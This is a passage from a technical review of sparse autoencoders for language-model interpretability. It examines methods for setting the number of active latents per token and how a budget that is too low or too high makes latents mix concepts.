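If the clusters are equally common, their average dimension is 47.6. With a fixed budget of k = 48, Top-K has enough latents for the three smaller clusters but not for the two larger. Raising k to 126 would cover all five but leave 120 latents to spare on every point of the smallest cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters, though not always in proportion, and kept the error below 20% on nearly all clusters across the settings tested.

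The number of latents needed ranged from 6 to 126, which is clear evidence that a fixed k is a poor fit for data of uneven dimension. But each point belonged to exactly one cluster, and therefore had only one concept, so the result is not evidence that the number of concepts varies.

Hindupur and colleagues also found that concepts differed in dimension in a network where they had not built in the difference. They trained two-layer transformers on strings from an artificial grammar with English word order, then trained SAEs on the activations halfway through the network. The activations clustered by part of speech, and some clusters needed more dimensions than others to account for 99% of their variance, so Top-K needed a different k for each part of speech to bring the error below 5%. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the sparsity level that gave the best detector also differed between parts of speech.

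The cluster for nouns, though, contains the activations of many different nouns, so its dimension partly reflects how much nouns differ from one another. A high-dimensional cluster could mean that each noun holds many concepts, or that each holds a few from a large pool.

To handle uneven dimensions, Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, which is a point in the space of activations, and its score depends on the activation's distance from that point:

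z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Sparsemax subtracts a constant from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the constant set so that the remaining values sum to one. With λ = 1 and three prototypes at squared distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5 from x, the latents have activations of 0.55, 0.45 and 0. If the squared distances are 0.1, 1.5 and 1.5, only the nearest latent is active, with a value of 1. The number of active latents depends on how many prototypes are almost as close to x as the nearest one.

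At one setting, SpaDE's number of active latents matched the dimensions of all five clusters almost exactly. In the two-dimensional test where JumpReLU had failed on the inner clusters, SpaDE detected both the inner and outer clusters perfectly. But its activations always sum to one. This constraint suits inputs with one concept better than a token like "Canada", where several concepts can be strongly present together. Hindupur and colleagues list their focus on mutually exclusive concepts as a limitation.

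### Position in the text

Lubana and colleagues looked for variation in natural text, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took the activations at one position in many different texts, scaled them to length one and compared them in pairs:

d = 1 / average of (xᵢ · xⱼ)² over all pairs of texts

This gives an effective number of dimensions, d, which is 1 if the activations are identical and m if they spread evenly over m perpendicular directions. In both models, d rose steadily with position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the positions within each text, which kept the same activations but removed their link to position. With the positions shuffled, d stayed almost flat, so the rise depends on where the tokens are in the text.

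Lubana and colleagues treat d as an approximation of the number of concepts needed to explain the data, and they conclude that this number varies with context. But d compares many texts at one position, so it measures how varied their activations are and not how many concepts any one of them holds. A simple model shows the difference. Let each activation be the sum of several equally strong concepts, drawn at random from a pool of perpendicular directions. The formula then gives:

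| Concepts in the pool | Concepts per token | Effective dimension d |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 925 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 92.5 |

When the pool grows from 100 to 1,000 concepts, d grows tenfold even though every token still holds one concept. With a fixed pool, d falls as tokens hold more concepts, because two texts then share more concepts and have more similar activations. Lubana and colleagues rule this out in their derivation by assuming that the product of any two concepts' strengths averages close to zero. That assumption fails when many concepts with positive strengths occur together.

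The rise in d could therefore come from differences between texts, which grow with token position. The first few tokens of a text have little context to distinguish them from those of other texts, but the five-hundredth follows 499 tokens that differ from text to text. Later tokens may well hold more concepts too, since the language model has more context to draw on, but measuring d is not enough to separate the two effects.

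The researchers also measured how much of an activation its context can explain, by projecting it onto the space spanned by the earlier activations in the same text. With 500 tokens of context, this projection captured up to 80% of the variance. Some of this would happen by chance. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, so 500 unrelated directions would capture about 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly across all dimensions, and more if it were concentrated in a few. Still, 80% is far above 22%, which is strong evidence against treating neighbouring tokens as independent.

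The overlap in concepts between tokens is weaker evidence about the number of concepts, because a token could share most of its concepts with the context and add a few of its own while the total stays constant. The overlap may also depend on the layer. When Lubana and colleagues trained a method that splits activations into a predictable part and a new part, the predictable part dominated in the middle layers they used, but not in a layer about 80% of the way through Llama. They suggest that the assumptions behind standard SAEs may suit deep layers better than early or middle ones.

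### One concept, several latents

Even a perfect count of active latents would not settle how many concepts a token involves, because one concept can use several directions. For example, if a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, the circle has one intrinsic dimension, since a single angle identifies the day, but it spans two perpendicular directions.

The number of latents used for a day depends on the dictionary. If the seven days lie at equal angles around the circle, with Monday at 0°, a dictionary with latents at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° can reconstruct every day exactly. It needs one latent for Monday and two for each of the other days, although Monday is no simpler than Tuesday. A dictionary with a separate latent for each day can also reconstruct every day exactly, using one latent each time. The two SAEs would give different counts for the same activations without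 either making an error.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined such curved shapes, or manifolds, in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as an age, a temperature, a day or a colour, and plotted the model's activations. The points lay on smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. The shapes also affected the model's predictions, which changed gradually as the researchers moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday".

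Bhalla and colleagues extend the weighted sum behind SAEs to this case. An activation is still a sum of concepts, but each concept contributes a point on its own manifold instead of a multiple of one direction. The number of concepts is the number of terms in the sum, and the number of directions needed is the total that those terms require. A token with three one-directional concepts would need three directions, and so would a token with one such concept and a day of the week, which takes two. The researchers present this as a model to reason with and leave open whether real activations satisfy the strict mathematical definition of a manifold.

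Bhalla and colleagues then tested whether SAEs represent each manifold with a small, fixed group of latents. The SAEs included Top-K, BatchTopK and JumpReLU designs, with L0 at 64, 128 or 256. Averaged over manifolds and SAE designs, reconstruction kept improving as latents were added to the group, well past the manifold's number of directions. Most latents responded to a limited part of a manifold, and their ranges overlapped. Bhalla and colleagues call this state dilution. These latents are not necessarily all active together. Seven latents for the seven days of the week, for example, would also form a large group with only one active at a time. But in synthetic data with known manifolds, Top-K SAEs with a large k did activate many redundant latents on each point.

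Years illustrate the problem. Most of the SAEs had some latents that activated on years with the same final digit, and others that carried information about the decade. A token for 1987 could activate one latent for the 7 and another for the 1980s. Whether these count as two concepts or as two parts of one depends on whether the language model uses them separately, which the SAE's activations alone do not show.

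Some active latents track properties that few people would list among a token's concepts. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts latents that are active on a large share of tokens into classes. One class tracks the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Another tracks parts of the activation that hardly affect which token the model predicts next but help regulate how confident the prediction is. A third lies almost entirely within the few directions in which activations vary most. Distance from the start of a sentence counts as a concept here because the model represents it, but it is much less clear that latents in the third class correspond to concepts. All these latents add to the number active on many tokens, whatever the text is about.

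Active latents also do not simply accumulate as concepts are added. If every concept had its own latent, adding an adjective before a noun should activate new latents on the noun and leave the old ones active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested this by placing more and more adjectives before a noun and recording which of the original latents dropped out. The share of lost latents increased with the number of adjectives in every model tested, typically by about 20 percent over five steps. Top-K makes some loss unavoidable, because each new latent has to displace an old one. A threshold imposes no such limit, so a loss would mean that the added context had lowered the old latents' scores. The model may still represent the original concept after its latent drops out, since a more specific latent may have taken over from a general one. A later section discusses this as absorption.

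### The size of the activation

Adaptive rules can also miscount concepts. With a fixed threshold, a larger activation can have more active latents than a smaller one with the same mix of concepts, as the example of token B at half strength showed. A comma with an unusually large activation could therefore have more active latents than "Canada".

This would be reasonable if the language model treated a larger activation as containing more concepts, but in many models an activation's size has little effect. Before each attention or feed-forward step, these models apply RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its length and then rescales each entry by a learned factor. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) tested the effect of size in Qwen3-8B, an open model that uses RMSNorm, by swapping either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. At the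 same layer, swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths.

They then changed how the SAE computes its scores:

s = eᵇ · ‖x‖ᵃ · cos(x, w) + c

Here x is the activation after subtracting the SAE's offset, w is the latent's encoder direction, and cos(x, w) measures their alignment. With a = 1 the score grows in proportion to the size of x, as in a standard SAE, and with a = 0 only alignment matters. Training sets a and could have returned it to 1 if size had helped. When all latents shared one exponent, it settled at about 0.26, so doubling an activation raised the aligned part of the score by only 20%. When each latent had its own exponent, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

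Both the standard and the cosine-scored SAEs used BatchTopK with an average of 80 active latents and explained about 77% of the variance, but they distributed their active latents very differently across tokens. Naihin and Stambler found 55,789 latents in the standard SAE that had no close match in the cosine-scored one. About 86% of these latents' firings were on the quarter of tokens with the largest activations, compared with the 25% expected if firing did not depend on activation size.

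On tokens where latents found only in the cosine-scored SAE were active, the standard SAE had 328 active latents per token and the cosine-scored SAE had 122. Both SAEs received the same activations from the same language model, so the gap cannot come from a difference in the number of concepts. Part of the spread in BatchTopK's wide histogram may likewise come from the SAE rather than from the number of concepts.

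The number of active latents still varied when size mattered less, with 122 on these tokens compared with an average of 80. But the comparison includes only tokens on which certain latents of the cosine-scored SAE are active, and tokens with many active latents are more likely to meet that condition. A histogram over all tokens under cosine scoring would be a fairer test, although it would still count latents rather than concepts.

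Cosine scoring also produced latents that matched human categories better. Naihin and Stambler measured how well the best single latent could classify texts by language, profession, topic and similar labels. Average accuracy over eight tasks was 66.7% for the standard SAE and 81.3% for the version with an exponent per latent. In shorter training runs, cosine scoring improved accuracy by 11.8 percentage points under BatchTopK and by 5 to 7 points under Top-K. The smaller gain under Top-K would be expected if size distorts how BatchTopK shares latents between tokens, because Top-K never compares scores across tokens. Since accuracy still improved under Top-K, competition between tokens is only part of the problem.

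However, an activation's size does seem to carry some information about sentiment, since the standard SAE did 3.5 points better on the sentiment task than the version with an exponent per latent. The benefit of cosine scoring also disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm, an older operation that subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling. Naihin and Stambler suggest that some information about size survives in these models, but they did not test this directly. GPT-2 Small, one of the two models that Bussmann and colleagues studied, also uses LayerNorm, so the results from Qwen3-8B may not carry over to it.

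## Can the budget for each token be learned?

A network can learn to set a separate budget for each input, but the budgets learned so far follow how difficult a passage is or how much another latent would improve the reconstruction, not the number of concepts. BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number of active latents vary without estimating it, because a latent is active whenever it scores high enough. Three newer designs estimate a number for each input and keep that many latents. Two others keep the usual selection rule but also carry forward information from earlier tokens, which doesn't count toward the sparsity limit.

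### Grading passages for complexity

In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) start from the idea that complex text needs more latents than simple text. They had GPT-4.1-mini grade the complexity of 260,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each from 0 to 10. Conceptual density makes up 25% of the grade, vocabulary and syntax 20% each, domain knowledge 15%, and logical structure and reliance on outside context 10% each.

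They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts a passage's grade as a weighted sum of the entries in its last token's activation. On Pythia-70m, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the grades and a typical error of 1.41 points. A small neural network reached a correlation of 0.74, only slightly higher than the linear probe's. On Gemma 2 2B, the correlation peaked at 0.81 in layer 22 of 26.

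The predicted grade c sets the budget through an S-shaped curve:

k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) / (1 + e^(−s(c/10 − 0.5)))

With k_min = 20, k_max = 320 and s = 6, a grade of 3.18 gives a budget of 95 latents, 5.39 gives 187 and 9.19 gives 298. Top-K then keeps the k highest scores as usual. In the example with a budget of 298, only 242 latents were active, presumably because the remaining scores were not positive.

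The probe trains first, and then the SAE trains with the probe frozen. For the last tenth of the steps, both train together, with a penalty that keeps the probe near its original weights.

On eight language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, AdaptiveK SAEs had lower reconstruction error than seven other designs, including Top-K and BatchTopK, at equal sparsity. They also did better than Top-K on RAVEL, which tests whether changing a few latents can alter one fact about an entity without altering others. For example, the test might try to alter which country Paris is in without altering the language people speak there.

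However, these SAEs had very little training. Yao and colleagues kept one activation per passage, or 250,000 in the training set, and used batches of 2,048, so training took about 122 updates. Published SAEs are usually trained on hundreds of millions of activations. The other designs had the same data, so the comparison was fair, but the leading design may not stay ahead over 100,000 updates.

It is also doubtful that the adaptive budget caused the improvement. The researchers varied s on Gemma 2 2B, which changes how far k can move away from its middle value:

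| Steepness s | Range of k | Average k | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 73.8% |
| 6 | 96–291 | 214 | 74.3% |
| 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 74.2% |

The variance explained rose by only 0.4 points between the narrowest range and the widest, even though the average k rose by 44. A wider range should have helped more if complex passages needed many more latents than simple ones. In another experiment, a higher k_max raised the average k from 214 to 313 and the variance explained from 74.3% to 76.8%. At that rate, 44 more latents alone should have added about one point. Yao and colleagues interpret the flat results as a sign that the method is robust to the choice of s. But the results also suggest that the average budget matters much more than how it is distributed across tokens, and the designer still controls the average through k_min and k_max.

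A more basic problem is that the grade describes a passage, while the budget applies to a token. The number of distinct concepts is one of five criteria for conceptual density, so if the criteria count equally, it contributes 5% of the grade. Long words and long sentences also raise the grade. A passage gets nearly the same grade whether it ends on a comma or on "Canada", so the probe learns to ignore the differences between tokens that a budget per token should capture. In Gemma 2 9B, k was 267 at the tenth token of a text and 290 at the thousandth. Yao and colleagues found similar reconstruction quality at every position and conclude that the method also works for single tokens, but this does not show that each token received the right k.

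### Matching the length of the activation

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, derive a stopping point from the activation itself. If x is a weighted sum of directions of length one, then

‖x‖² = (z₁² + z₂² + …) + (terms from the overlap between directions)

When the directions are almost perpendicular, the overlap terms are small, so the latents' combined norm, √(z₁² + z₂² + …), should be close to the norm of x. The top-AFA (Approximate Feature Activation) rule adds latents in order of score until the two norms match.

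In the "Canada" example, the strengths are 3, 2, 1 and 1, so the running total of their squares is 9, 13, 14 and 15. The total reaches the activation's squared length at four latents, which is the correct number, without anyone having to choose k.

But the scores have to be accurate. If each is 10% too high, the total passes 15 after only two latents. If each is 10% too low, the total for all four concepts is only 12.15, so the rule keeps adding latents for absent concepts. To keep the scores accurate, Lee and colleagues add the squared difference between the two norms to the training loss.

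If the encoder has no offset, doubling an activation doubles both the scores and the target, so the count stays the same, which is an advantage over a fixed threshold. But the norm doesn't determine how many concepts are present, since one concept with a strength of 10 produces the same norm as 100 perpendicular concepts with a strength of 1 each. Lee and colleagues prove that the squared norm approximates the number of active latents when every activation is either 0 or 1, but SAE activations aren't limited to those values.

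The theorem behind the method is also weak at realistic sizes. It bounds the mismatch between the squared norms in terms of ε(m − 1), where m is the number of latents and ε is the largest overlap between any two directions. The SAEs for GPT-2 Small had 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions. At that size, the theorem gives an upper bound on the latents' norm only if ε is below about 0.00008, but ε cannot be below 0.035 for that many directions in 768 dimensions. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the approximation works, though it may still work in practice because few latents are active at once and their overlaps partly cancel.

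In tests on three middle layers of GPT-2 Small, top-AFA reconstructed better than Top-K and BatchTopK on two of them, but only when the additional loss term had a weight of 1/32. Other weights gave worse results than standard Top-K, and Lee and colleagues leave the reason open. A designer who uses top-AFA therefore has to tune this weight instead of k.

### Training a predictor

In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict the budget from the activation. Ordinary Top-K needs a whole number, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow, so during training they replace it with Soft Top-K, which gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1 and makes the weights add up to the predicted budget k̂. If k̂ = 2.3, for example, the two highest scores might get weights near 1, the third about 0.3 and the rest almost 0. A small change in k̂ then causes a small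 change in the reconstruction.

A training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes the scores and sets negative ones to zero.
2. The predictor computes k̂ = σ(MLP(x)) · k_max. MLP is a network with one hidden layer as wide as the dictionary, and σ maps its output to a number between 0 and 1. The designer sets k_max to twice the target average k.
3. Soft Top-K turns the scores and k̂ into weights, and the decoder uses each score multiplied by its weight.
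4. The loss adds a penalty on the average k̂ to the reconstruction error, along with the usual auxiliary term for dead latents:

penalty = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(β(average k̂ − k)))

With β = 5, the penalty is close to zero while the average is well below k, and it grows by about one for each latent the average is above k. A token can therefore have a large budget if other tokens have small ones.

With soft weights, a latent with a tiny weight still reaches the decoder, so the SAE can pass information through latents that barely count towards k̂. Stępień and colleagues prevent this near the end of training by switching to ordinary Top-K, which they also use after training. On Gemma 2 2B, they make the switch for the last 10,000 of 146,484 steps, rounding k̂ to a whole number and freezing the predictor. The encoder and decoder can adapt to the switch, but the predictor keeps the budgets it learned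 when information could still pass through low-weight latents.

Training on Gemma 2 2B took about 6 hours, compared with about 2.5 hours for the other designs on the same hardware. Most of the extra time comes from Soft Top-K, which becomes a bottleneck for dictionaries of around 65,000 latents. The predictor also adds a layer as large as the encoder, and this layer remains after training.

The best evidence about what k̂ measures comes from images. Stępień and colleagues trained SoftSAEs on CLIP, a model that represents a whole image as one vector. The images with the lowest k̂ mostly showed a single object, often a bird, on a plain background, while those with the highest k̂ usually contained text or several objects. Covering parts of a complex image with black rectangles lowered k̂, but blurring those parts or filling them in to match the background lowered it more. The researchers suggest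 that the network partly treats the rectangles' sharp edges as information. A black rectangle doesn't add more concepts to an image than a blur does, but the resulting vector may well take more latents to reconstruct.

### Is the variation under a threshold incidental?

Stępień and colleagues justify the extra machinery by criticizing BatchTopK. They argue that its number of active latents varies between inputs, but that this variation is "largely incidental" and not a real adaptation to complexity, because several high scores may reflect redundancy or noise instead of several concepts. The Qwen3-8B results in the previous section partly support this argument, since the size of an activation affected how many latents passed the threshold.

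But BatchTopK's allocation has a rationale. Ayonrinde bases the nearly identical Mutual Choice on adaptive computation, which is research on networks that use more computation for harder inputs. When the scores are accurate and the directions are orthonormal, the allocation also reduces error as much as possible, as the earlier example showed.

SoftSAE optimises almost the same thing. Its penalty depends only on the average k̂, so one more latent adds the same penalty on every token. The predictor should therefore raise a token's budget for as long as the next latent reduces the error by more than this added penalty. For tokens A, B and C in that example, an ideal predictor would choose budgets of one, four and one, as BatchTopK did.

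The two designs can differ when the scores are misleading. Suppose two latents have almost the same direction and both score highly on a token that contains their concept only once. A threshold keeps both. SoftSAE's predictor takes the whole activation as input, so it could learn that such tokens need one fewer latent. But it sets only the number of latents, and Top-K still keeps the highest-scoring ones. Both duplicates therefore stay, and the weakest latent is dropped, even though it may be the only one for a different concept.

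The criticism is a fair warning against reading BatchTopK's counts as numbers of concepts. It applies almost as strongly to SoftSAE, because its predictor is trained to improve reconstruction, not to count concepts. AdaptiveK uses an outside standard, but that standard measures how difficult a passage is. If SoftSAE allocated latents better than a threshold does, it should also reconstruct better at the same average number of active latents, but on Gemma 2 2B it explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK at every target. A more direct test would compare k̂ with the true number of concepts in synthetic data. Stępień and colleagues evaluated SoftSAE on CLIP and Gemma, where that number is unknown.

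### A budget for what is new

Latent counts may also vary across tokens because of context. A language model carries the topic, style and other information forward from token to token, and a standard SAE has to use latents to encode this information again at every token.

Lubana and colleagues designed Temporal Feature Analysis to exempt the predictable part of each activation from the sparsity budget. The method treats an activation as the sum of a predictable part and a novel part. It encodes the current and earlier tokens with a shared dictionary, then uses attention to blend the earlier codes into the predictable part, giving more weight to those most relevant to the current token. It subtracts the result from the activation and applies Top-K or BatchTopK to the remainder, which is the novel part. Only this part has a sparsity limit and is assumed to be independent from one token to the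 next. The researchers acknowledge that even this weaker assumption may be false.

On Gemma 2 2B, Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructed activations about as well as Top-K and BatchTopK. The predictable part supplied 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's norm, but on its own it explained 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained about 65%. So the novel part still has to capture most of what distinguishes one activation from another within the sparse budget. The predictable part can also use any number of latents, so it does not give a short list of the concepts carried over.

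Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give each latent a memory. BatchTopK selects the new activations a on each token, and every latent mixes its own into a running state h:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

The decoder takes h as input instead of a. Each latent has its own λ between 0 and 0.999, which training adjusts to improve reconstruction. At λ = 0, the latent behaves like one in a standard SAE. At λ = 0.9, an activation of 10 adds 1 to the state, and about 0.35 of that remains ten tokens later.

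Most latents ended up with a short memory. In Luo and colleagues' examples, the short-memory latents responded to particular strings, such as "all of", while those with the longest memories followed subjects such as cosmology. Even the slowest-decaying example from Gemma 2 2B, with λ = 0.918, loses half its state in about eight tokens, so it must reactivate repeatedly to follow a subject through a long text.

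In this design, about 22 latents are newly active on an average token, but 400 to 500 have a non-zero state. The larger number probably overstates how many concepts the language model currently represents, because a latent's state fades at a fixed rate even if the model has already stopped representing the concept.

The memory did not improve reconstruction. Persistent SAEs explained 73% of the variance on Gemma 2 2B, the same as BatchTopK, and 93% on Pythia-160M, where BatchTopK explained 94%. One likely reason is that the language model has already copied the relevant context into the current activation, which is available to a standard SAE. Luo and colleagues found that adding the previous token's latents to a standard SAE's reconstruction removed only about 0.4% of the error on Gemma and at most 0.9% on Pythia. The memory adds only 16,384 parameters, one per latent, while the attention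 step in Temporal Feature Analysis needs about 1.07 billion for a dictionary of that size.

Neither method learns how many new latents a token should have on average. Luo and colleagues set this number to 20 for both language models, although Gemma's activations have three times as many dimensions as Pythia's.

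## What happens when the average budget is wrong?

If the average budget is too small, an SAE learns mixtures of concepts, even when it can divide that budget freely between tokens. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrate this on synthetic data and find signs of the same problem in two language models. They mostly use BatchTopK, so the problem in these experiments comes from the average, not from a fixed count per token. It can affect nearly every design described so far, because the designer controls the average, either directly or through a penalty.

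### A budget of 1.8 for two concepts

Their smaller toy model, described in the first section, has five concepts and a true L0 of 2. The concepts have perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Concept 0 tends to occur with each of the other four (a correlation of 0.4), which are unrelated to one another.

With an average budget of 2, a BatchTopK SAE with five latents recovered all five concept directions. The researchers then lowered the budget to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, so that any change would come from the loss rather than a bad starting point. The latents for concepts 1 to 4 all drifted towards concept 0, but not towards one another. When the researchers reversed the correlation, so that concept 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, the same four latents picked up a negative component of concept 0's direction. Without any correlation,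 they did not drift. The latents mixed concepts more as the correlation grew stronger and as the budget fell, and below a budget of about 1.7 they hardly resembled the concepts.

Negative mixing may be common in language models, because many pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Strengthening this latent to steer the model would also push the activation away from "Harry Potter", and the opposite of a concept's direction may not represent anything in the model.

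### Why training leaves the correct dictionary

The "Canada" example, with "country" at strength 3 and "noun" at 1, shows where the pressure comes from. With a limit of three latents, a correct dictionary drops "noun" and has an error of 1. Suppose the "country" latent is tilted slightly, by adding 0.1 of the "noun" direction and rescaling to length one. It then adds a little of "noun" whenever it is active, and the error on "Canada" falls to 0.49. On tokens that have "country" at the same strength without "noun", such as the adjective "Canadian", the error rises from 0 to 0.09. The tilt therefore reduces the total error if tokens like "Canada" are more than about a sixth as common as tokens like "Canadian".

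A smaller tilt reduces the overall error even when such tokens are rare, because the gain shrinks in proportion to the tilt and the harm in proportion to the square of the tilt. With a tilt of 0.01, the gain is 0.059 and the harm is 0.0009. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove the general result for a Top-K SAE without offsets and with perpendicular concepts. If some inputs hold more concepts than the budget allows, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it.

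They also work through the smallest case, with two concepts, two latents and a budget of one. Concept 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with concept 2 on another 40%, always at strength 1. The correct dictionary has an average error of 0.4 because it drops concept 2 every time. Changing latent 1 to a 60:40 mixture of the two concepts reduces the error to 0.154. Keeping latent 1 on concept 1 and pointing latent 2 at the sum of both concepts reduces the error to zero. An SAE can therefore reconstruct every input perfectly and still have no latent for concept 2.

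The general proof does not quite match the experiments. It requires only that two concepts sometimes occur together, and the tilt it derives is always positive. In the experiments, uncorrelated concepts did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The likely reason is that the proof leaves out the offset. An offset can supply the average amount of a dropped concept on every token, so the latents only have to correct for deviations from that average, and the sign of that correction depends on the correlation. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, observed an offset doing this when they trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent concepts. The latent matched one concept cleanly, and the offset contained the other at a strength of 0.2, its average.

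The condition in the proof applies to individual inputs, so a Top-K SAE can meet it on some inputs even when k equals the true average. If the five concepts in the toy model were independent, about 32% of inputs would contain more than two. With correlated concepts, those inputs would push a Top-K SAE towards mixing even at k = 2, whereas BatchTopK could give them more latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test this difference. They expect their BatchTopK results to apply to Top-K because the two designs are so similar.

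### Too low and too high

The larger toy model has 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations and a true L0 of 11. At a budget of 11, the SAE recovered all 50 concepts. At a budget of 5, every latent mixed concepts together. At 18, some latents also mixed concepts, but many were still correct.

When the budget is too small, mixing lowers the reconstruction error, so training encourages it. When the budget is too large, many different dictionaries reconstruct the inputs perfectly, so minimising the loss need not produce the correct one. An earlier blog post, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, suggests that the two errors affect different latents. In its model with 20 concepts and a true L0 of 5, budgets of 4 and 3 did the most damage to latents for frequent concepts, while budgets above 5 mainly damaged those for rare ones. At a budget of 8, most latents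 were badly wrong.

An SAE can recover from a budget that is too large more easily than from one that is too small. On the 50-concept model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved the budget gradually to 11 over the first 25,000 training steps and kept it there for the last 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct concepts, while the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents. They conclude that the mixtures learned under a small budget form a local minimum that is hard to escape during training. Starting high and lowering the budget is therefore the safer choice when the right average is unknown.

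Another remedy in the blog post is to train one SAE with two budgets at once and add up the two reconstruction errors. With budgets of 4 and 8, and 20 times as much weight on the error at 8, the SAE recovered all 20 concepts, although neither budget was the true one. With equal weights, some mixing remained. On a real language model, the designer could not tell which weight had worked.

### Why reconstruction plots can reject the right dictionary

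Papers on SAEs usually show the trade-off between accuracy and brevity by plotting reconstruction error against L0. A design with lower error at the same L0 counts as better.

For the 50-concept model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE with the correct dictionary and gave it a budget of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 inputs was 4.88, while a trained SAE with the same budget and a dictionary full of mixtures had an error of 2.73. The trained SAE also had the lower error at a budget of 1, where its latents bore almost no relation to the concepts. On a plot of these results, a training method that always found the correct dictionary would look like a step backwards. Their companion post, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, concludes that lowering L0 changes what the latents represent, rather than simply leaving some of them out, as the idea of a trade-off implies.

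The criticism affects some of the evidence in earlier sections. For example, the comparisons by Bussmann and colleagues used average L0s of only 16 to 64. If the right L0 for those SAEs was much higher, some of BatchTopK's advantage in reconstruction could reflect more effective mixing. The plots do not show whether this happened. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) continues the practice, plotting reconstruction quality for SAEs with L0s of 80 and 160.

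Better reconstruction can also mislead for reasons unrelated to a small budget. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger synthetic test, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time according to what the earlier ones left unexplained, reconstructed the activations best but matched the concepts poorly. When the researchers packed the concepts into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better and matched the concepts even worse.

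### Feature hedging: the same problem with too few latents

Mixing also occurs when the dictionary is too small. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. An SAE with fewer latents than concepts can often reduce its squared error more by reconstructing several correlated concepts imperfectly than by reconstructing one of them exactly.

The simplest test uses one latent and two concepts. The second concept occurs only on inputs that contain the first, and on 20% of those. The latent learned a mixture, with about a quarter as much of the second concept as of the first. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because mixing in the second concept does not make the latent active more often. When the second concept could also occur alone but remained correlated with the first, a strong enough penalty prevented mixing. An SAE with two latents learned both of these correlated concepts correctly.

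To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent's direction had included part of a missing concept, it should lose that part once the concept has its own latent. The researchers measured how much more the old latents' directions moved along the new ones than along random directions. In one case, a new latent responded to code that loads CSS, the language for styling web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such code.

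On Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell sharply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero. L0 had much less effect. In BatchTopK SAEs with L0s from about 5 to 200, only the lowest values increased hedging, and only slightly. The hedging measure captures only concepts that the 64 new latents add, so it would barely detect mixing between concepts that already have latents, as in the five-concept model. The small effect of L0 here therefore need not conflict with the later emphasis on it.

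The best budget also depends on dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-concept model, the cleanest latents appeared near an L0 of 7.6. On average, 7.6 of the 25 most frequent concepts are present at once, compared with 11 of all 50. Even at that L0, the latents contained some of the other 25 concepts. The correct L0 therefore depends on both the SAE and the language model, and it is lower than the average number of concepts per token when the SAE lacks latents for some concepts.

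### Detecting the mixing in a real model

With no list of true concepts to check against, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. Their measure, decoder pairwise cosine similarity, is the average overlap between latents' directions:

c = average of |dᵢ · dⱼ| over all pairs of latents

Every direction has length one, so each term lies between 0 and 1. If the concepts are perpendicular, a correct dictionary has c = 0. Suppose training has added the same extra concept to two latents, with a weight of 0.3 in each. Their directions then overlap by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and c goes up. Mixing with opposite signs also raises c because the measure uses absolute values. In the 50-concept model, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when the researchers used only 40 dimensions, which forced the concept directions to overlap.

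A low value does not prove that a dictionary is correct. A latent for "country plus noun" and another for "country minus noun" are perpendicular if the two concepts are equally weighted, but each mixes both concepts. If a language model stores related concepts in similar directions, the correct dictionary would have more overlap than some incorrect ones.

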